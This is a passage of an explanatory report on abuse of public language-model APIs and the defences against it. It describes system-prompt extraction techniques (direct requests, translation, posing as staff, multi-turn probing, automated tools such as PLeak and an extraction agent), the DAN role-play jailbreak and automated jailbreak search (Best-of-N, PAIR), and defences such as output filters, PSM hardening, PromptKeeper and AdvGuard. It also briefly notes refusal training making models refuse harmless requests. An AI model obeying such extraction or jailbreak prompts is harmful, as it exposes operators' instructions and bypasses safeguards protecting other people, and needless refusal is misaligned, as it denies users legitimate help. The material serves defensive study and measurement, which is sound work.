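# Common abuse of public language-model APIs and the defences against it

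## What a language-model API is and how its abuse is observed

A language-model API is an internet address, or endpoint, where programs send text and receive a model's answer. The provider is the company that runs the model, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An operator is a business or developer that uses a provider's API to build a product, such as a shop's help desk or a coding tool. Opening an account usually takes little more than an email address and a payment card, so the services attract abusers as well as ordinary customers.

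Four kinds of abuse have recurred since 2022 and 2023. Some people ask a model for malware, software that damages, spies on or takes over other people's computers. Some try to make it reveal the operator's hidden instructions, which is called system-prompt extraction. Others send jailbreaks, often by script and in large numbers. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Still others use encoding tricks, which put a request or an answer into a form that the model can read but a filter cannot.

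### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a furniture shop's online assistant when her table will arrive. The shop's program sends the provider her question, a system prompt and a key. The system prompt contains the shop's prewritten instructions to the model, such as to answer questions about orders, be polite and promise no refunds. The customer normally never sees it. The key is a long secret string that identifies the shop's account. The provider's server checks that the key is valid, that the account is in good standing and that it has not exceeded its limit of requests per minute. An input filter checks the text and lets it through. The model then receives the system prompt and the question as one sequence of text and produces an answer. An output filter checks the answer, and the shop's program displays it. The provider logs the account, the time, any flags from the filters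 and often the text itself.

Some providers run the filters while the model is generating text, and some services have one filter or none. Careful companies add their own filter and log.

The shop knows which customer typed what, but only for its own customers. The provider has the traffic of every operator, but because the shop's requests all arrive under the shop's key, the provider may be unable to tell the shop's customers apart. One abusive customer can therefore make the shop itself look abusive. Who can notice an attack depends on the step at which the attack happens.

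| Pattern | Where it acts | Who can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for malware | The user's text, and then the model, which writes the code or refuses | The provider, through its filters and log; the operator, if it keeps a log |
| System-prompt extraction | The model, which receives the hidden instructions and the user's text together | The operator, whose text leaks; either party can compare an answer with the system prompt before it goes out |
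| Jailbreaks sent by script | The model's refusal training, and the account check, which has to cope with the volume | Mainly the provider, whose log covers many accounts; one operator has only its own part |
| Encoding trick | The input filter or the output filter | Often nobody at the time; the log preserves the text for anyone who decodes it later |

### Shared names for the attacks

Security teams use three public classifications to compare their findings. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten main risks to applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 ranking as follows: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply-chain risks, poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of a model at the owner's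 expense), misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for searching), and careless handling of a model's output. Prompt injection means input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, so it includes jailbreaks. System-prompt extraction fits best under hidden context exposure, and a scripted sweep that runs up a bill falls under unbounded consumption. None of the ten headings mentions requests for malware. The list ranks dangers to an application and its owner, whereas a user who obtains working malware harms somebody else.

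The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared its experts' ranking of risks with thousands of real incidents, and the two sometimes differed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on raw incident counts alone. OWASP kept it in first place because, it argued, teams work hard to defend against injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This explanation is plausible, but incident counts could not disprove it.

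The second classification, ATT&CK, comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts what intruders do in computer networks into tactics (their goals) and techniques (their means). Version 20, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise networks and adds techniques that involve AI. Revisions make older counts harder to compare with newer ones. For example, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned into the categories of version 18. Their largest category was Defense Evasion, which version 19 split in two (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Guru and colleagues also found no entry in version 18 for an AI system that directs an intrusion on its own.

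ATLAS is MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics and separate entries for three of the patterns above:

- "LLM Jailbreak" covers any means of getting round a model's safety behaviour to obtain output it should withhold, including changes to the model's own weights.
- "Extract LLM System Prompt" covers both prompting the model and finding the text in a configuration file.
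- "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" covers instructions hidden from people or filters, by encoding among other means.

Each entry has a maturity grade. Feasible means that research has shown the technique to work, Demonstrated that testers have shown it on a realistic system, and Realized that an attacker has used it in an actual incident. MITRE grades jailbreaks as Realized and system-prompt extraction only as Feasible. Many system prompts have leaked onto the public internet, so the Feasible grade probably reflects which incidents MITRE has on file more than how often extraction happens. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists new entries on agents (models that use software tools by themselves), including entries for stealing credentials from an agent's configuration and for smuggling data out through its tools. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes scripted exercises for defenders that begin with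 prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

### Refusal training, classifiers and account enforcement

Refusal training happens before a model reaches any customer. Developers train the model on sample requests paired with the answers they want, including refusals, then reinforce the answers that human raters or another model rank higher. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across the model's numerical weights, so there is no written rule for an engineer to look up or correct. It is strongest for requests that resemble the training examples and weaker for unusual phrasings or long conversations. Jailbreaking is the search for these weaknesses. MITRE describes a contest in which attackers rework a prompt until it succeeds, while providers keep strengthening their models against new prompts. Refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer's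 question about how to "kill" a stuck process.

A classifier is a separate model, or a small probe attached to the main one, that scores a request or an answer. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the provider blocks the text or flags it for review. Engineers can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, and it may still catch a prompt that gets round the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers alongside blocklists, hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files) and reasoning models, which work through a case at greater length and cost more to run. The hard cases are dual-use requests, which both defenders and attackers could have reason to make. Guru and colleagues report that, on its most capable models, Anthropic blocks individual requests for prohibited activity such as ransomware development and directs riskier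 dual-use work to a verification programme for people who defend networks.

Account enforcement acts on the customer. At OpenAI, staff may review what the automated systems flag, and the company can then warn the user, restrict the account or close it, considering the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. Users can appeal. Enforcement can draw on patterns across requests, such as a thousand nearly identical prompts in an hour. However, it is slow, so some harmful answers will have gone out before a ban, and a banned user can try to open another account.

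### Two measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the forbidden result, or the share of test questions on which at least one attempt does. The two rates can differ widely. If a test makes ten attempts at each of 200 forbidden questions, and the attack succeeds twice on each of 30 questions and never on the rest, the rate is 3% by attempts (60 of 2,000) and 15% by questions (30 of 200). The rate by questions matters more against an attacker with a script, who can easily retry after nine failures. Both rates also depend on what the testers count as success, since a model may agree to help and then produce code that does not run.

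The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defence wrongly flags or blocks. If a filter stops 5 of 1,000 harmless requests, its rate is 0.5%. Because most traffic is harmless, even a low rate can mean that most flags are mistakes. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are abusive, and the filter catches 95% of the abusive ones. It then flags 950 abusive requests and 4,995 harmless ones (0.5% of 999,000), so about five of every six flagged requests are harmless. If the provider lowers the threshold for flagging to catch more abuse, the filter also flags more harmless requests.

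### Where the evidence comes from

Providers' threat reports are the richest source, because only the provider holds the conversations, the account's history and the payment details together. But providers are highly selective about the cases they publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel the company has found. They come from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and organised fraud. They would not include more ordinary misuse, such as a teenager asking for a program to record a classmate's keystrokes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also consists of case studies. Even the 832 accounts in the Anthropic study are a selection, because Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify. They also acknowledge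 that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk they measured. Every published case is one that the provider eventually caught, which makes its defences look better than they are, and outsiders cannot check the underlying conversations.

Honeypots are decoy servers that record whoever contacts them, so their data does not depend on a provider's choice of cases. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, which by default requires no login. Most of what they recorded was automated scanning. This method captures what happens to open servers, but not what paying customers send to a commercial API. The decoys also gave prepared replies instead of running a model, so visitors who wanted to use one had little reason to stay. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one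 of the four decoys, which suggests that a single decoy misses most visitors.

Prompt logs recovered from attackers' own machines, such as those that Cisco's security group Talos has examined, can contain failed requests, requests to several providers, and what the attacker did with the answers, all of which the other sources lack. These logs over-represent careless attackers, because more disciplined groups leave less behind. Anthropic describes one criminal operator, known as frkoo, who exposed the address of a staging server and several access tokens. A set of logs may also come from a single person, whose habits may differ from those of other attackers.

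Laboratory benchmarks run a fixed set of questions against a model. Researchers know exactly how many attempts they made, so benchmarks are the proper source for attack success rates and, if harmless questions are added, for false-positive rates. But benchmarks are less realistic than observations of actual abuse, because the researchers write or choose the questions and no one bans their account partway through. The model may also be out of service by the time the results appear. Benchmarks measure how well a defence withstands attacks but not how often attacks occur.

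### Accounts banned, and the missing share

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported 1.1 million bans for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half (Anthropic, January 2026). For January to June 2026 it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, July 2026).

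The eightfold rise in these totals does not show that attacks rose eightfold, because the totals cover breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on where Anthropic offers its products, as well as harmful use, and the company gives no breakdown by reason. The 2025 pages had mentioned only the usage policy, but the wider wording was already in place for the 1.45 million figure, so a change of definition does not explain the jump. Mass registration might explain it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers of access who replace each banned account with a new one, and a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Growth in customers or better detection could also have contributed.

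Appeals give a partial check on mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals, compared with about 4% in late 2024. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because most banned users never appeal and some of them will have been innocent.

OpenAI publishes less on this point. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of child-safety reports (126,597 for the first half of 2026) and of government requests for data, but not of banned accounts. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company's filing under that act covers ChatGPT and several other services in the EU but not the API, and it counts warnings as suspensions.

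There is no public figure for the share of all API traffic that is abusive. A provider can count only the abusive requests it detects, and it would have to decide how to classify dual-use requests, such as a question about picking locks that could come from a burglar or a locksmith. The number of banned accounts cannot replace a count of requests, since one account may have sent a single prompt and another a million. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so no one company can see all the abuse.

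The nearest public figure is the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from customers who broke its rules. It was an estimated 5% to 7% in the first nine months of 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A customer who broke a rule once may have spent most of their money on ordinary work.

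## Requests for the hidden system prompt, since 2022

The first public leaks of hidden prompts came in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Developers were then building products on OpenAI's GPT-3 by joining their instructions and the user's text into a single string and sending it to the API. On 11 September, Riley Goodside showed that the user's text could override the developer's instructions. GPT-3 dropped a translation task and wrote what the user wanted, even when the instructions included a warning about tricks. Simon Willison named this weakness prompt injection. His article *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) also showed that users could exploit it to make the model print the developer's instructions. He expected such leaks to matter commercially because a start-up's main asset might be a carefully written prompt.

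Within days, a user got a live product to state its initial instructions. The product was a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and its instructions were to respond positively and in the "we" form. On 16 September, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he could prevent the older kinds of attack on websites but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes two aims of the attack that Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro distinguished in November 2022: goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model do a different task, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it reveal its instructions. The blogger Shawn Wang used prompt leaking to expose the prompts of the Notion AI assistant, according to The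 Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*.

The best-known leak came in February 2023. Microsoft presented a chat version of its Bing search engine on a Tuesday, and the next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, obtained its system prompt. The text gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and told it not to disclose it. It also told the chatbot to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent" (quoted in Willison, 2023). According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023), another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same text on Thursday by posing as a developer at OpenAI. By Friday Liu's original request no longer worked, but he soon found another that did. Microsoft confirmed the following week that the prompt was genuine.

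Microsoft's prompt relied on the model obeying an instruction to keep the prompt secret. The leak showed that a model might obey such an instruction in most conversations and still reveal the text to one persistent user, who can then publish it for everyone to read.

### Why models repeat their instructions

The system prompt and the user's message reach the model together, both as tokens (words or pieces of words). Databases once had a similar weakness. If a program pasted a visitor's name into a database command, the visitor could type a command instead, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent solution for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build one on their existing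 architecture.

Developers trained later models to recognise markers between the system prompt and the user's text. But these markers are also tokens, and the model learns only a tendency to give one part more weight than the other. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) found that this separation did not protect prompts. Its attack recovered at least nine-tenths of the text for 86% of the prompts given to GPT-4. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) identifies the model's readiness to follow instructions as the main cause. A request to show the prompt is itself an instruction, which competes with the operator's instruction to refuse.

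A model that perfectly separates the system prompt from the user's messages still needs rules about which parts of the prompt it may repeat. A furniture shop's system prompt may contain both the returns policy, which the assistant has to explain to customers, and a rule about which sofa to recommend first, which the shop would prefer to hide. Ordinary answers can also reveal such a rule, since a customer who asks for sofas ten times and always sees the same one first can guess it without asking about the prompt.

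### Kinds of attempt

The simplest method is to ask directly for the instructions. Some users instead ask the model to repeat or complete a text, which makes the request look like a routine writing task and exploits the model's strong tendency to continue a pattern. Asking for the prompt in translation or in a new format has a similar effect and may also get the answer past a filter. Other users try to persuade the model, for example by claiming to be a member of staff.

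An attacker can extract a system prompt over several turns by asking questions that each look harmless. They may first ask about the assistant's general purpose and later ask for the exact wording of a rule. Researchers have also automated the search for requests that reveal the prompt. PLeak, a method from 2024, optimises requests on a substitute model and then sends them to the target. LeakAgent trains an attacking model by rewarding it for leaks.

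In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 14 single-turn and 14 multi-turn techniques to choose from. The agent favoured techniques that had worked before and those it had rarely tried. The researchers ran it against 41 commercial models in January 2026 and counted all 41 as successes, 33 of them after a single direct question. Models available only through an API took an average of 4.8 turns, compared with 2.4 for models with downloadable weights and 1.3 for versions that hobbyists and small groups had retrained.

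### How researchers score a leak

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a leak. Suppose a bicycle shop uses this ten-word system prompt: "Answer politely. Recommend the red bicycle. Never promise free delivery." An attacker might make any of three guesses.

| Attacker's guess | Exact match | Word overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer politely. Recommend the red bicycle. Never promise free delivery." | Yes | 10 of 10 words | The same |
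| "Answer politely. Recommend the red bicycle. Always promise free delivery." | No | 9 of 10 words | The last rule is reversed |
| "Be courteous, suggest the crimson bike, and do not offer shipping at no charge." | No | 1 of 10 words ("the") | The same |

Exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear in the guess. Word overlap is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues counted an overlap of 90% or more as a success. The second guess meets that threshold even though it reverses the delivery policy. The third reveals everything in the prompt but falls below the threshold.

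Overlap measures can score a version that reverses an instruction's meaning above a faithful one, and this affects published results. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise it. A version that told the agent to refuse each step scored 84% on an overlap measure, while a faithful version in a different format scored 27%.

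Researchers therefore also measure similarity of meaning. One method uses an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. Another uses a second language model to judge whether the guess preserves the meaning. In *PSM*, Jawad and Brunel (2025) sent polite requests to GPT-5 mini with no defence in place. Word overlap detected leaks in 0% of attempts, while a judge model detected them in 54%. Li and colleagues also measure the share of a prompt's important terms (such as tool names and restrictions) that the attacker recovers.

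On a live service, the attacker has no original to check an extracted prompt against, and the model may produce a plausible but false one. Zhang and colleagues therefore sent about a hundred differently worded requests, at a cost of less than a dollar per hidden prompt on GPT-4, and checked whether the answers agreed, since false prompts tend to vary from one answer to the next. For most of the models they examined, more than 90% of the guesses their method rated reliable were correct.

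Zheng and colleagues also relied on agreement between answers, which weakens their figure of 41 successes out of 41. Only 2% of their extractions were word for word. Another 29% recovered specific rules, while 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general commitments to be helpful and harmless. A model could give such a description consistently from its training, even without a hidden prompt. Cases with a known original provide stronger evidence. Their extraction of the prompt for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had an embedding similarity of 0.89 to the text that xAI had published, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

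### Added instructions and output filters

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of prompts that leaked despite such a sentence, while Das and colleagues found added instructions effective against attacks they had written by hand.

Jawad and Brunel compared several defences on three OpenAI models, using 30 invented system prompts and Raccoon, a public collection of 59 attacks. The percentages below are the share of attempts that leaked the prompt's meaning, according to the judge. For the rows on other languages, they added a request to each attack for the answer to be in a language such as French or Portuguese.

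| Defence | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 59% | 27% |
| Decoy instruction placed before the real ones | 39% | 41% | 32% |
| Plain instruction not to reveal the prompt | 28% | 51% | 11% |
| Output filter | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Output filter, answer in another language | 32% | 48% | 11% |
| Optimised suffix (PSM) | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Optimised suffix, answer in another language | 9% | 6% | 3% |

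The output filter in this test blocks any answer that shares five consecutive words with the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that such a filter reduced the success rate of their basic attack on GPT-4 to 0%. But it recognises only the original wording, so translated or encoded answers pass. This weakness is worse with stronger models, which follow requests to disguise their output more reliably. When Zhang and colleagues asked for disguised answers, the filter still stopped nearly all leaks from the smallest of three models but let through 68% to 80% from the largest, Llama-2-chat-70B. They also recovered Bing Chat's prompt through Japanese after the same request in English had failed. A strict filter may also block good answers, since many replies about returns will share five consecutive words with the returns policy.

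PSM, short for Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, is a form of prompt hardening, which means rewriting or extending a prompt to make it harder to extract. It searches automatically for a better protective text to put at the end of the system prompt. A language model proposes five candidate texts. The program tests each against 50 attacks and a set of normal questions, then shows the best candidates and their scores to the model and asks for five more, for ten rounds. The score, where lower is better, is the leakage plus a heavy penalty if the answers to normal questions get worse:

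score = leakage + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − usefulness)

A candidate with a leakage of 0.2 and a usefulness of 0.85 scores 0.2 + 100 × 0.05 = 5.2. A candidate that leaks more (0.6) but keeps a usefulness of 0.92 scores 0.6, so the search selects it for its lower score. An operator can run this search with ordinary API access, and the finished text adds almost no cost to each request.

A script that tries many attacks could still extract a prompt despite the low rates in the last two rows. The rates are per attempt, and 8% of 59 attempts is almost five successful extractions per prompt on average. Jawad and Brunel kept the Raccoon attacks out of the search, which makes the test fairer, but nobody in the experiment designed attacks against the finished suffix.

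### PromptKeeper and substitute prompts

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) detects leakage statistically, by comparing how likely an answer is with the system prompt and without it. If the prompt makes the answer much more likely in a way that suggests leakage, the system discards the answer and generates another from a dummy prompt, which has a similar structure but contains only general instructions. The user therefore receives a normal-looking reply rather than a refusal, which would confirm that the question had come close to something hidden.

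This method can catch a paraphrase that a word filter would miss. It requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to its words and control over how the answer is generated, so a provider can use it more easily than an operator. The replacement answer is generated without the operator's specific instructions, so it will be less useful when the test flags an innocent question.

An operator can also give the model a substitute prompt, so that it never receives the original text. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), Pape and colleagues search for a substitute that produces the same behaviour but means little to a reader. They tested it with the attacks of Zhang and colleagues, which often recovered the whole of a conventional prompt. In their published example, the attacks recovered only a short piece of role-play from the substitute, without the important instructions.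 ProxyPrompt (Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the words with an optimised set of the numerical values that the model computes from words. Jawad and Brunel point out that both methods often need access to the model's internals. An operator who can send only text to a commercial API can't supply ProxyPrompt's numerical values. A substitute also can't hide the model's behaviour, since it must make the model act as the original prompt would.

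### AdvGuard and detection across queries

All these defences examine one prompt or one answer at a time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents AdvGuard, a three-stage system that looks for extraction in the pattern of a user's questions. It sits in front of the model and reads only the incoming queries.

The first is a prompt-level detector, a small language model trained on known extraction attempts. It gives each query a risk score between 0 and 1, and AdvGuard can immediately block a query that scores above 0.8.

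The second stage builds a similarity graph for each session. Every query becomes a point in the graph, and an embedding model turns it into a list of numbers. AdvGuard finds the most similar earlier query by cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. AdvGuard links the two points if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using 10,000 harmless queries. It then adds up the similarities of all links in each connected group.

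Suppose a user asks a shop's assistant four reworded questions about its guidelines, and the threshold for linking questions is 0.70. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose those of the first two questions are just (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their cosine similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96, so AdvGuard links them. If the third question has a similarity of 0.90 to its closest predecessor and the fourth 0.85, the group's total rises from 0.96 to 1.86 and then to 2.71. Another customer asks about a delivery date, a lamp, the lamp's price and a job vacancy. The second, third and fourth questions have similarities of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.10 to their closest predecessors. Only 0.75 passes the threshold, so the total is 0.75.

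Once a group contains 30 queries, AdvGuard uses a statistical outlier test to check whether the total strength of its links is unusually large. A customer who asks for thirty revisions of the same letter would also produce a large total, so the third stage, a graph classifier, examines the shape of the group. Four links of equal strength have the same total whether they form a chain, in which each query resembles the one before, or a star, in which all resemble one central query. The classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise which arrangements and strengths tend to accompany extraction. If it identifies an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

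The researchers mixed queries from four attack methods with five sets of harmless queries, using one attack query for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attack queries (its recall), with a false-positive rate at or below 3.4%. The two existing detectors in the comparison caught only about 35% and 71% of LeakAgent's queries. AdvGuard's false-positive rate was below 1% in 16 of the 20 combinations, and the four higher rates all came from a set of mathematics problems, perhaps because such problems resemble one another. With real multi-turn conversations as the harmless traffic, recall was 100% and false positives ranged from 1.3% to 3.4%. The graph classifier reduced false positives from 6.7% to 3.2% on one set of conversations.

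Nayan and colleagues then placed AdvGuard between the model and two attacks that adjust their queries based on the model's replies. It cut the share of system prompts recovered exactly from 73–95% to at most 1%. PromptKeeper did about as well in the same test, and Prompt Obfuscation nearly as well, but both need more access than AdvGuard. Placing reminders before and after the user's text did much worse, and on one of the four models the attacks still recovered at least 90% of system prompts exactly.

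These results are limited to four small open models, including GPT-2 from 2019, and to queries in English. One query in ten was an attack, but the share on a real service is probably far smaller. In the earlier example of a million requests with 1,000 abusive ones, a false-positive rate of 3.4% would produce about 34,000 mistaken flags. The graph also needs 30 related queries before it contributes, and Zheng and colleagues allowed their agent only 20 attempts per model. Against an attacker who uses so few queries, AdvGuard depends on its prompt-level detector, which caught at least 95% of attack queries in one test but only 69% in another.

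AdvGuard is also not designed to catch attackers who spread their queries over several accounts or sessions, because it builds a separate graph for each session. Nayan and colleagues argue that splitting an attack requires more queries and makes the results harder to combine. That may deter a curious individual, but it would hardly deter the owner of thousands of fraudulent accounts, such as the network that Anthropic found reselling access to its models. Only the provider could connect such accounts, and it would have to compare different customers' queries to do so.

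### Whether a prompt can stay secret

Zheng and colleagues conclude that prompt secrecy is "not achievable with current technology". Besides surveying 41 models, they tested defences on four leading models as of January 2026, using system prompts whose text they knew. Without a defence, the average similarity between the extracted and real prompts was 0.719. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. A long instruction describing the attack techniques and how to respond to them reduced the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

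In November 2026 Li and colleagues reported a test on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in which a plain defensive instruction looked much more effective. With the instruction, their own attack recovered 14.6% of the prompts' important terms, down from 49.9%, and the most basic attack recovered 2.7%, down from 13.4%. They had not adapted any of the attacks to the defence, so they expected the attacks to do badly. A determined attacker would adapt, as Liu did with Bing in 2023.

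The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they emphasise different measures. In the test by Li and colleagues, similarity of meaning fell by about a tenth, from 81.4% to 72.6%, which is not far from the 6% that Zheng and colleagues found. A plain instruction seems to protect the details of a prompt better than its general sense. Operators often most want to protect details such as the name of an internal tool or the stock level at which a program reorders goods.

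Similarity scores also need a baseline. Zheng and colleagues take scores above 0.5 as a sign that attackers can still extract substantial information. But when Li and colleagues tried a basic attack on six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers, it recovered none of the important terms and still scored between 53% and 63% on similarity of meaning. The two groups scored similarity differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a score near 0.6 may reflect little more than a shared subject. The evidence is strong that a persistent user can learn roughly what a prompt contains. It is much weaker that no defence can protect the exact text, particularly since PromptKeeper and AdvGuard held exact recovery to about 1% against the attacks in their tests.

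### Prompts as property and prompts as public documents

Many operators have good reason to treat a prompt as property. The model behind a product is often available to any competitor, so the prompt may be most of what the operator has built, and people buy and sell prompts in online marketplaces. A leaked prompt may also help an attacker plan further attacks, because it can show which exceptions the model allows and which tools it can use. Li and colleagues found that adding an extracted prompt to a later prompt-injection attack raised the attack's success rate from 13% to as much as 77%. The true effect is probably smaller, because they also changed the wording of the attack, and even extracted prompts that contained almost none of the important terms raised the rate to 41%.

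Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, that "prompts are not secrets". That implies keeping passwords, keys and access rules out of the prompt, as OWASP also advises in its guidance on prompt leakage. If the furniture shop's prompt contains a staff discount code, one successful extraction reveals it. If the prompt tells the model to show customers only their own orders, a jailbreak may expose other customers' orders. The shop can avoid both problems by checking discount codes in its own software and passing the model only the logged-in customer's orders. A leak would then reveal the shop's style and sales advice, but would not give access to discounts or other customers' orders.

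Some companies have published their prompts. Amanda Askell of Anthropic posted a version of Claude 3's system prompt in March 2024, and xAI has put Grok's on GitHub. Publication lets users see what a company has told its model to do, and lets researchers check extracted prompts against the original. When Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt in several languages, every version lacked the same three sentences of the published text and contained one extra sentence. The researchers thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt after it was posted.

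A model developer loses relatively little by publishing its system prompt, since a competitor who copies Claude's prompt still does not have Claude. A small company whose product consists of a prompt and someone else's model would give away much more. Such a company may still find it worthwhile to harden the prompt and watch for repeated attempts to extract it, because these measures make copying slower and more expensive even if they cannot prevent it.

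## Jailbreak prompts sent by script, since 2023

Users of ChatGPT began sharing jailbreak prompts in December 2022, within weeks of its release. Many of the early ones relied on role-play. The best known, DAN (short for "do anything now"), told ChatGPT to play a character who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. Such prompts exploited a conflict in the model's training, which had taught it both to do what users ask and to refuse harmful requests. Users needed no skill to copy one from a forum and add a question.

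Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted by December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. The platforms' users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Nearly four in five of the 803 accounts that shared these jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The DAN family first appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, reached other forums about a month later and stopped spreading after October. Another family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to post it where providers might see it.

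The researchers then tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families on 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. On GPT-3.5, the prompts succeeded in 69% of attempts on average, and the best prompt succeeded in 99.8% of its attempts. But GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, because the forbidden areas included political lobbying and legal advice as well as malware. The average jailbreak therefore raised the success rate by only about 28 percentage points.

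On 6 November 2023 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT on which 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%. OpenAI could block the prompts in circulation but not every rewording, and a program can reword prompts much faster than a person can.

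### From copied prompts to automated search

The simplest program stores a list of jailbreak templates, puts a question into each, sends them all and records which ones get an answer. Each attempt then takes almost no effort, but automation doesn't make a template more likely to work, and every copy fails once the provider recognises the template.

Best-of-N, a method from 2024, keeps sampling randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds. The attacker doesn't need to know why a version works, and a filter that matches a fixed text misses these requests because the text keeps changing.

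A script can also use a second model to rewrite each failed prompt based on the target's reply. The best-known example is PAIR, introduced in the 2023 paper *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Because each attempt draws on earlier failures, such a program may need far fewer attempts than one that varies prompts at random. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a study of how 92 participants wrote jailbreak prompts, followed by a prototype that generated them automatically.

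More recent methods need less information from the target. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, published in 2026, uses only whether the provider blocked each query, and it defeated filters that had withstood human testers. However, it needs many queries. When Sabolić, Basani and colleagues compared it with PAIR in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), they allowed PAIR 9,600 queries for each forbidden request and Boundary Point Jailbreaking 250,000.

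Criminals have also taken an interest in automation. *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, by Stevens of the security company Bitsight, describes forum and Telegram discussions from July 2025 to July 2026 about programs that retry after a refusal and test prompts on several models. Bitsight also found a forum post advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023. These discussions are better evidence of what people want to do than of what works, since many of the prompts shared on such forums have never worked reliably.

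### The arithmetic of repetition

An attack that nearly always fails can still succeed if a program repeats it often enough. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

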